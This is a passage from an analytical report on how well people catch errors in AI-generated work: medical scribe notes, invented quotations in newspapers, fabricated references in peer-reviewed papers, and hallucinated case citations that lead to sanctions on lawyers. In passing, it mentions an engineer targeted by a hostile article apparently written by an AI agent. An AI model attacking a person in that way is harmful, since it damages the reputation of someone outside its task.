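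The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that scribes are safe, because none of these studies tracked what happened to patients. A rough calculation shows how many signed errors could go unnoticed. Topaz and colleagues mention a health system that used scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. At the UC Davis rate, about 133,000 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. If doctors caught 90% of these, they would have signed about 13,000. If one in a thousand of those injured someone (an invented figure), there would be about 13 injuries, which a large health system could easily attribute to other causes.

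Errors are also likely to be underreported. Companies that make medical devices must report serious injuries to the FDA, but Topaz and colleagues say that most scribes count as administrative tools and have no specific FDA oversight. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and clinicians can't report errors they don't notice. If a patient is harmed and the hospital has deleted the recording and the draft, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the software or the doctor introduced the error.

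## How have invented sources and quotations got past editors and peer reviewers?

Editors usually weren't present at the interviews an article quotes, and peer reviewers have read only some of the papers a manuscript cites, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-written note took part in the consultation it describes. Editors and reviewers assume the author has seen the sources, so they look up a few points that seem doubtful and trust the rest. An author using generative AI can submit quotations and references from sources nobody has seen, and the text looks the same as if the author had seen them.

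Rachel Andrew's team publishes technical documentation for Google's Chrome browser. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, she writes that she used to rely on an "implicit contract" in which experts supplied accurate material and her writers made it readable. She had also learned to recognise plagiarists and people who knew less than they claimed. Now she receives polished drafts containing errors that the experts have missed. Some experts had asked AI to improve the wording, and it altered the code or the meaning. Others had relied on AI to research an unfamiliar subject.

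Her team therefore has to check whether software has the functions a draft describes and whether people said the words attributed to them. That takes more editors with technical knowledge. Andrew knows of no serious error that got through at Chrome, so her account is evidence of extra work, not of failed review. The best evidence of failures comes from newspapers and journals.

### A reading list that nobody edited

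On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books by real authors. The chief executive of the paper's owner admitted that ten of the entries were false, in an apology that Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. 404 Media reported in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that one was *Tidewater*, a novel that Isabel Allende never wrote.

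Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had generated the list with AI. PEN America quotes him as saying that he normally tries to vet such material but "missed this content entirely". King Features, part of the publisher Hearst, sold the guide to newspapers. It said that it strictly forbade its writers to create content with AI, and that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed using it. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that King Features declined to answer questions about its policy. Even with such a ban, someone has to check a list to find invented books, and it is unclear whether anyone at King Features did.

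Nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times reviewed the AI-generated summer guide before the paper printed it. The circulation department had bought the guide to save money, and the paper had never reviewed inserts from this supplier. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The newsroom's union said its members hadn't known about the section, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025).

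Readers had no way to know this, because the cover carried only the Sun-Times's name. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that newspapers usually label bought-in material. The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the same guide. IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* reports that the Inquirer's publisher said producing content with AI broke the paper's internal rules, but those rules had no effect on a supplement written outside the newsroom.

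A book blogger noticed the fake titles on Monday evening and posted a photograph of the list. The Sun-Times's managers learned of the problem the next morning, after the photograph had spread on social media. The newspaper's statements suggest that the list got through because the paper assumed its supplier had edited it, much as K&L Gates assumed that Ellis George had checked its cases. Dan Sinker, a writer whom Belshaw quotes, concluded instead that nobody involved had cared, which may be true of some of them.

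Apparently no editor looked at the list, so a publisher's name on a page is not evidence that anyone reviewed it. For the same reason, we can't use the episode to judge how well editors spot invented books. In the EU, a newspaper that did this would not qualify for the exemption from labelling, because nobody examined the substance of the text.

### Summaries that turned into quotations

The technology news site Ars Technica had its own staff, a written AI policy and a reporter who specialised in AI. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had been the target of a hostile article, apparently by an AI agent. Shambaugh told the site he had never said the words it attributed to him. Ars Technica took its article down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, acknowledged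 that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, gives reporter Benj Edwards's account of the error. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from the source material. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of an exact quotation. He said his co-author had no role in the error, so the second byline did not mean that a second person had checked the quotations.

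Neither Edwards nor Fisher explained what an editor had checked before publication. Fisher confirmed that the quotations were false, but the story about the fever and the failed tool comes only from Edwards, who had reason to present the mistake as innocent. Whether or not that story is true, an editor who searched the source material for the quoted sentences would not have found them.

The New York Times also published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). An editor who follows Canadian politics might well have missed the error, because a fair summary of a politician's views sounds like something the politician would say.

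The longest series of false quotations came from a publisher that required human oversight of AI. Peter Vandermeersch had run the Irish division of Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, and had edited NRC, one of its Dutch papers. In 2025 the group made him its fellow for journalism and society, and he wrote a newsletter that covered journalistic standards in the age of AI, among other topics. The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports that NRC investigated the newsletter after an NRC journalist couldn't verify some of the quotations. NRC found that 15 of 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the publications Vandermeersch cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements.

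Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He falsely quoted Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, as predicting that the next frontier of journalism would be "immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said this, she replied that she hoped not, because it made her sound like an idiot. The quotation is so vague that an editor might have asked for its source.

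Some of the posts also ran as articles in the group's newspapers, including the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026). Editors there had a chance to check the quotations but evidently either didn't or missed the invented ones. The writer was a celebrated editor who had until recently run the company, and few people would have been harder for them to question. Mediahuis's chief executive said nobody had followed the group's principles of diligence, human oversight and transparency, but the company did not say in its statement who should have provided the oversight.

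A publisher can also say its staff checked an article and still print errors. In late 2022 CNET, an American technology site, began publishing short personal finance articles drafted by AI, and told readers that its staff had reviewed and fact-checked them. After other journalists pointed out mistakes, CNET went back over the 77 articles in January 2023 and corrected 41, though many of the corrections were minor. One article had claimed that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. At least one of CNET's reviewers missed this error, which an editor could have caught without checking a source.

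### Contributors and experts who do not exist

In other cases the source was an invented person. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired had caught a supposed freelance journalist, Margaux Blanchard, in the same way a year earlier. Both newsrooms discovered the deception while handling payment, not during editing. Editors can miss invented facts because they can ask a contributor to confirm a fact, and a contributor who made it up will confirm it.

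Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, reports a variation that the usual check on quotations would miss. A journalist can quote an expert's email word for word, and an editor can confirm that the quotation matches the email, even though the expert doesn't exist. The editor would have to look for evidence that the person exists, such as a professional registration or a former colleague.

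Tobitt notes that commissioning editors have exposed some fake journalists before publication. Her list also includes real writers whose use of AI came to light. Like Charlotin's database of court decisions, it can't show what share of fakes get stopped, because a newsroom that turns down a suspicious pitch has little reason to announce it.

Journalists also invented quotations before AI. In 1998 The New Republic dismissed Stephen Glass, who had made up people, events and quotations for years and had forged notes to satisfy the magazine's fact-checkers. Glass knew he was lying and had to work at it, whereas Vandermeersch and Edwards, if their accounts are true, believed their quotations were real. Editors used to get a useful answer when they asked an honest writer "Are you sure she said this?", but a writer who has mistaken a summary for a transcript will sincerely say yes.

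### What peer reviewers look at

Peer reviewers for journals and scientific conferences, who are usually unpaid, judge whether a paper's methods are sound, its argument holds and its results are new. They may notice when the references omit an important earlier paper. But confirming that every listed paper exists has never been part of their job, because until recently an author had little reason to cite one that didn't.

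*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a presumption of trust. In its survey, 76.7% of the reviewers who responded said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. The survey had only 94 usable responses. The true shares may be higher, because people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

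Checking a few references works well when an author has been careless throughout, but it is likely to miss a single invented reference in a paper that otherwise looks careful. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If four reviewers each check five at random, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 41%. Most affected papers seem to be of this kind. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that suspected inventions were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few.

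Checking a few references will usually expose a paper that contains many invented ones. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references examined were invented. A reviewer who looked up five of those 30 at random would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one fake. The paper was still published, so probably nobody checked that many.

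Looking up every reference would take reviewers a great deal of time. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and assigned each paper three to five reviewers. If each paper had 40 references and each reference took a minute to look up, four reviewers per paper would spend about 57,500 hours in total, mostly repeating one another's checks. Having one person check each paper's references would take a quarter of the time, but conferences have not usually assigned anyone to do this.

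The authors who most need checking may also be writing more. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose papers contained suspected inventions had published far less before 2023 than others in the same fields, but had caught up by 2025. On arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, these researchers' output relative to the comparison group nearly doubled. Zhao and colleagues think AI writing tools are responsible, though they did not observe anyone using one.

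The computer scientist Martin Monperrus concludes that people should not check AI-generated work at all, because software can always produce more than they can read. His argument is persuasive for looking up titles, which a database search does better than a human reviewer. But it is much weaker for judging whether a cited experiment supports a claim, since AI reviewers have also missed most of the errors in tests of this.

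### The invented references at NeurIPS

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references it couldn't find, and staff then examined each one. They judged 100 references, in 53 papers, to be AI inventions. Those papers were 1.1% of the ones examined, and each had got past three to five expert reviewers. GPTZero benefits commercially from such findings, but it published the references, so anyone can check them.

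Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, found that 66 of the 100 fake citations were invented outright and 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real paper with the wrong authors. Another four gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, which would reassure a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title. Of the affected papers, 92% contained only one or two fakes.

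Ansari argues that the fakes got through because each combined several kinds of false detail, and reports that all 100 did so. But the study's method assigned every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so that result was almost guaranteed. Some of the fakes were also easy to spot. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. A simpler explanation is that the reviewers didn't read the reference lists closely.

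### How common invented references are

Other conferences have the same problem as NeurIPS. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three language technology conferences and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), they examined 17,842 papers in total, and the share affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

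Books also contain invented references. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports an analysis by the journal Nature and the company Grounded AI, which estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. The estimate covers books and conference proceedings as well as journal papers, according to a passage of the feature quoted by Boing Boing. It is extrapolated from 65 confirmed cases among some 4,000 publications, all from five large publishers, so it may not hold for smaller ones. In one example, a dental paper cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac for an article he didn't recognise, whose title resembled that of a paper he had posted online but never formally published.

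The largest audit of individual references, published in The Lancet in May 2026, examined 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

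Rates from different audits are hard to compare, because the researchers used different tests.

| Audit | Papers examined | What counted as an invented reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, with GPTZero's data | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Flagged by software, then confirmed by staff | 1.1% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from three conferences | Matched no existing work | 2.59% of papers in 2025 |
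| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security venues | No close match for the title, then confirmed by hand | 1.61% of papers in 2025 |
| The Lancet audit | 2.47 million biomedical papers | Title absent from four databases | 0.36% of papers in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million from four archives | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |

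False positives are a serious risk in all of them. A genuine reference can fail to match because its title is misspelled, the software misread the file, or no database lists the source, such as an old government report. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 references that software had flagged for Xu and colleagues, and found only 739 (29%) invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fake. Its standard was deliberately strict, so some of the other 434 may also be fake. Still, a journal that rejected every paper with a flagged reference would mostly punish honest authors for typing errors.

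In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview, Topaz calls false positives the hardest technical problem his team faced. The team used a language model for a first screening, had people validate the results, and reached 91% accuracy. If that means 91% of the 4,046 references they counted as fabricated really were, about 360 were genuine.

Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references by title and measured the share with no match each month, rather than judging individual references. The share was roughly stable before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they treated it as the baseline for ordinary errors and attributed any later excess to AI. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025, but their data ended in August and they assumed that the trend would continue.

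Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet team found there over more than three years. The Lancet team counted only references it could identify individually, and may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues may have counted too many, because they attribute the whole increase to AI. If databases were slow to add the newest papers, for example, genuine references to those papers would look invented. The two teams agree that the steep rise began in mid-2024, but the actual number remains very uncertain.

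Both also looked mainly at titles, which misses a reference like one in *Testing Our Foundations* that gave a real title and the right conference but listed the wrong authors throughout. A title search also can't show whether a source has been misrepresented.

### What journals and moderators catch

Topaz, an expert on medical AI, began his audit after an editor caught an invented reference in his own commentary. He had used an AI tool to polish the text and had checked the references, because he knew that such tools invent them, but he missed one that the tool had inserted. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that it also got through several layers of peer review before the editor questioned it. Human review can therefore catch invented references, but in this case it depended on one attentive editor.

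Zhao and colleagues measured how often journals remove such references. They followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from a preprint server to the published versions. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The other 14.7% were gone, possibly removed by an author, a reviewer or a copy editor. But the researchers could follow only published papers, which leaves out any that a journal rejected after a reviewer noticed a fake, so peer review as a whole probably stops more than 14.7%.

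Moderators at arXiv, who screen papers before posting them, kept out some invented references, but an estimated 78.8% got through. The rate of suspected invented references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones. The moderators weren't checking for invented references, so papers that contain them probably tend to have other faults that moderators notice.

Some false references are human mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite studies from long before generative AI that found wrong authors, wrong years and even non-existent sources. They also cite an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that researchers copied a substantial share of their citations from other papers without consulting the originals. Peer review didn't reliably catch those errors either. Most did limited harm, since a reader given the wrong page number could usually still find the paper.

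Readers can't find the paper a fabricated reference cites because it doesn't exist, yet the reference tends to stay in the published record. By the time of the Lancet team's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. Review articles, which summarise earlier research and often inform treatment guidelines, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

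Later authors can then copy the fakes. One of the invented references at NeurIPS had already appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from that version, but a person could equally have copied it. Each copy makes the fake look more genuine, even to an auditor. When Zhao and colleagues couldn't find a title in their main databases, they searched Google Scholar and accepted the reference as real if several papers cited a work with that title. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would therefore have passed their check.

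## Do penalties and personal responsibility make professionals check?

Publishers seldom act on invented references, but American courts often fine lawyers who sign filings that cite invented cases. The threat of a penalty can improve checking only if a check would reveal the error and the person signing expects someone else to notice it if they don't.

### The case for blaming the person who signs

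A lawyer knows the client's case and a doctor has heard the patient, so each can notice mistakes that the software's developer could not. Both can also refuse to sign, and both can lose their licences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reports that in *Bunce v. Visual Tech. Innovations*, Judge Kai Scott of the federal court in Philadelphia warned lawyers who forget their duties that "it will be your name and license on the line, not ChatGPT's".

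A signature also establishes who must answer for an error. Without one, a client might face what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which so many programmers and managers contributed to a failure that nobody is clearly accountable.

### The case against

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes Nissenbaum's problem but worries instead that a person will take the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

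In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because that software was in control. The driver may also have been looking at her phone. Soon afterwards the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, and the driver faced possible criminal charges. Yet her job was to watch a system that rarely required intervention and take over instantly when it did, a task people do badly.

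A doctor is in a similar position if her hospital deletes the recordings, fills her day with appointments and has her sign AI-written notes in the evening. If a note leaves out something she has forgotten, she can't catch the omission. A lawyer who files an invented case is in a very different position, because he usually chose the software, he decided when to file, and he could have looked up the case in minutes.

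Elish doesn't claim that the person nearest the failure always takes the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way of knowing, and plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the manufacturer and its software. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The Uber driver could have watched the road, and partial control arguably justifies partial blame. That supports dividing the blame between the driver and the company, which is close to what Elish wants.

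Green (2021) criticises the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents on algorithms such as the risk scores judges consult before deciding whether to detain a defendant. Most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight therefore makes a flawed system look safe to adopt, and when the system fails, its buyers and makers can blame the staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

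The argument applies fairly well to drafts of messages to patients. A hospital can defend the software by saying that a doctor reviews every reply, even though doctors in the simulated inbox described earlier missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The argument applies less well to invented legal cases. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so evidence that people are bad at correcting predictions is only weak evidence about whether they can check citations in a database.

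Rules can also hold both the organisation and the professional responsible, as the ABA's do by giving duties to managers. Green would still allow human review, but before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that people can oversee it, and then win public approval. Few hospitals or law firms seem to have produced evidence that people can oversee the algorithms they use.

### How judges divide the blame

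In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in federal court in Brooklyn, the defendant's lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and had not confirmed that the citations were accurate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026). One of the cases did not exist. In October 2026 Judge Margo Brodie found that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction. A magistrate judge had already decided only to warn him, and Brodie could overturn that decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. She called the errors "egregious" and said the magistrate judge could well have punished them.

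Other judges have had to decide which of several lawyers to penalise. A lawyer from another state often has to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in the court hearing the case. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them and spared the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

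Sparing him rewards honesty, and he had less control over the brief than its writers did. But if courts accept late delivery of a brief as an excuse, local counsel have less reason to insist on seeing drafts early. He could also have asked for more time. In *Bunce*, where the lawyer also blamed a deadline, Scott said the court would readily have granted an extension.

In another case, involving the company IBSpot.com, a Philadelphia judge fined the New York lawyer responsible for the draft $4,000 and did not fine the local counsel. According to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026), the judge faulted her for dismissing a subordinate instead of taking responsibility for supervision. The subordinate had become something like a crumple zone inside the firm, taking the blame in her place.

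Courts often penalise the lawyer but not the firm. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court for business disputes, demanded one firm's written AI policies and noted that it could hold a firm jointly responsible (LexBlog, *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, 2026). In November a judge of that court fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 but chose not to penalise the firm (Krebs, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, 2026). A Colorado judge, however, sanctioned both a lawyer and her firm (Mealey's, *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct*, 2025).

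Clients can lose more than their lawyers. In *Flycatcher* the client lost the case by default, and the lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a dispute over overtime pay, the employees' lawyer paid $250. But the judge also struck the motion to approve a settlement, barred the lawyer from filing another and found him an inadequate representative of the group. The parties then agreed to dismiss the case, according to Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*. The other employees in the group had no practical way to check his citations.

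### Vendors, doctors and newsrooms

Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and litigants, so a judge can't use it to fine a company whose software invented a case. In two cases where fake citations reportedly came from legal research tools, the court took the matter up with the lawyer. The citations in *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025) came from Descrybe.AI. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that the eight fakes in what appears to be the IBSpot.com case came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

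Vendors' contracts also tend to make checking the user's job. OpenAI's terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Such warnings can help protect vendors from liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. The journalist investigated and published nothing. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. A journalist who had published the claim would probably have had a much weaker defence.

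A disclaimer gives a vendor less protection if the vendor also exaggerates its product's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. A doctor who believes that only one summary in 100,000 contains a serious error has little reason to look for errors, so the advertisement may make doctors review summaries less carefully.

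A patient injured by a mistake in a signed note can sue the doctor for malpractice, and usually the hospital that employs her. But the patient must prove the mistake caused the injury, and the doctor's insurer normally pays any damages. If one missed error in a thousand injures someone, as in the earlier illustration, a doctor could miss hundreds without any legal consequence.

In journalism, the known penalties have mostly fallen on writers. Ars Technica dismissed its reporter and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, but neither announced a penalty for an editor who had failed to check. The EU's fines for unlabelled text, by contrast, fall on the publisher.

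### Do sanctions deter?

A self-interested lawyer saves money by checking if

cost of checking < chance of a fake in the draft × chance of a penalty for it × size of the penalty

Suppose, using invented figures, that checking 30 citations takes a lawyer an hour and a half at $300 an hour, or $450. If one draft in 20 contains a fake and courts penalise half the fakes that lawyers file, a $4,000 fine has an expected cost of only $100. The fine would have to exceed $18,000 to make checking worthwhile, or $9,000 if courts caught every fake. Lawyers may have other reasons to check, since losing clients or a licence could easily cost more than that, and those who bill by the hour can charge for the check. But a lawyer who thinks the software never invents cases sees no risk of a fine, so raising the fine gives them no reason to check.

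Penalties also depend heavily on what a lawyer does after someone notices the error. A Maryland court took no further action over erroneous citations because the lawyer had already taken corrective steps after another judge's order, according to Langham (2026). In the IBSpot.com case, the judge cited the New York lawyer's failure to correct herself. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes, which limits the harm, but it also lowers the penalty they can expect for skipping the check if they are prepared to apologise.

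Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama thinks ordinary penalties have failed. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, two motions by lawyers at Butler Snow contained five cases that ChatGPT had invented. She removed three of the lawyers from the case, but released two others and the firm without sanction. Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track to* reports that she wrote that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The number of cases doesn't show that fines have failed, since there might have been many more without them. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* questions whether severe public sanctions are the right response to such errors, since they could damage a lawyer's career.

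Some lawyers keep citing invented cases after a penalty. The lawyer in *Bunce* had already paid $2,500 for doing so when he filed another, and Scott fined him $5,000. At the hearing he asked for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense". In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, the judge imposed a $10,000 penalty on the plaintiff and its lawyer, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. Invented cases kept appearing, even in the brief opposing further sanctions, and the court then awarded $85,056 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review. But lawyers who start checking after a fine don't appear in later orders, so these examples can't show how common relapses are. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in the 114 cases Pfefferkorn examined, though some had had little time to be caught again.

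Rising case counts are also a poor test of whether penalties make lawyers check. Recorded American cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, while some penalties became harsher. Suppose AI-assisted filings quadrupled in that time, and courts became twice as likely to notice a fake and twice as likely to mention it in a decision. Recorded cases would have risen sixteenfold even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. If Charlotin is right that cases declined during 2026, better software could explain the decline even if penalties deterred no one.

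Researchers would need separate data on each possible cause.

| What may have changed | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| How many filings involve AI | Anonymous surveys of lawyers about recent filings |
| How often the software invents cases | The same research questions put to each year's tools |
| How often lawyers leave the fakes in | A random sample of filings, with every citation looked up |
| How often courts and opponents notice | The share of fakes in that sample that anyone challenged |
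| How often judges write about them | The share of challenges that led to a written decision |

Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, for something close to a random sample of its filings. Morgan Lewis checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found none fabricated, according to Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'*. Finding no fakes in 330 filings gives about 95% confidence that no more than roughly 1% of similar filings contained one. But the result comes from Butler Snow's own submission to a judge who was considering sanctions, and it doesn't show whether the firm's lawyers checked AI output well or seldom used AI. Still, such an audit is feasible, and a court could run one every year on filings from many firms. If the rate of fakes fell faster in courts that had begun to impose heavier penalties than in those that hadn't, deterrence would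 be a plausible explanation.

### What a certificate adds

Some courts also make lawyers certify that they have verified their citations. Since Rule 11 already requires the verification, a certificate can help only by reminding lawyers of the duty or by making a breach easier to prove. The second benefit may matter more than it seems. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) explains that in *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla had to find that the lawyer had acted in bad faith before she could impose sanctions on her own initiative. A lawyer who forgot to check might escape sanctions under that standard, but would find it much harder to plead carelessness after falsely certifying that he had opened every case.

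But the risk of being caught in a false statement doesn't deter everyone. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the judge ordered a lawyer to explain why her briefs cited nonexistent cases. She said in a sworn statement that she manually cross-checks case names and docket numbers against legal databases. The judge found that she obviously had not done so for these briefs, because any such check would have exposed the fakes at once, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). He fined her $2,500. Her statement described her "typical" process, and a lawyer could just as easily sign a certificate in similarly general terms.

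Other lawyers could sign a vague certificate sincerely. The lawyer in *Bunce* had checked his citations with an AI-assisted research tool, and argued that the standing order on AI that applied to him did not clearly require "human verification only". The lawyer in *Buchanan* used about six AI tools to check one another, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review. All three might have said truthfully that they had verified their work, unless the certificate required them to state that a person had opened each source.

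Researchers could test whether certificates work by studying court filings in Florida. In May 2026 the state's supreme court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Researchers could look up the citations in random samples of filings from before and after the rule took effect, and compare the results with those for filings from neighbouring states in the same months.

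## Which changes to the review process catch more errors?

A penalty gives reviewers a reason to look for errors but doesn't make them easier to find. Giving reviewers more time, quicker access to the sources or a reason to form their own view first might help. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on small groups or people without professional training, and few produced a clear improvement.

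### Deciding before seeing the draft

A doctor could write down her own answer, such as "possible clot, must be seen today", before the software shows its draft reply. This is meant to restore some of the reviewer's independence. Psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person reason when deciding. Medicine used such steps before AI, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

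In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "forcing" versions of a task, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing versions, people either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

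| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI did much better still on those questions. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so people in the forcing versions presumably also rejected some correct suggestions. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than waiting.

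People also tended to like and trust the system less when they did better at resisting its mistakes. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* predicts that professionals in medicine and law will tolerate such steps better than consumers do.

Later results with language models are less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and AI to work together on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The dermatology physicians described earlier also answered first, and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted.

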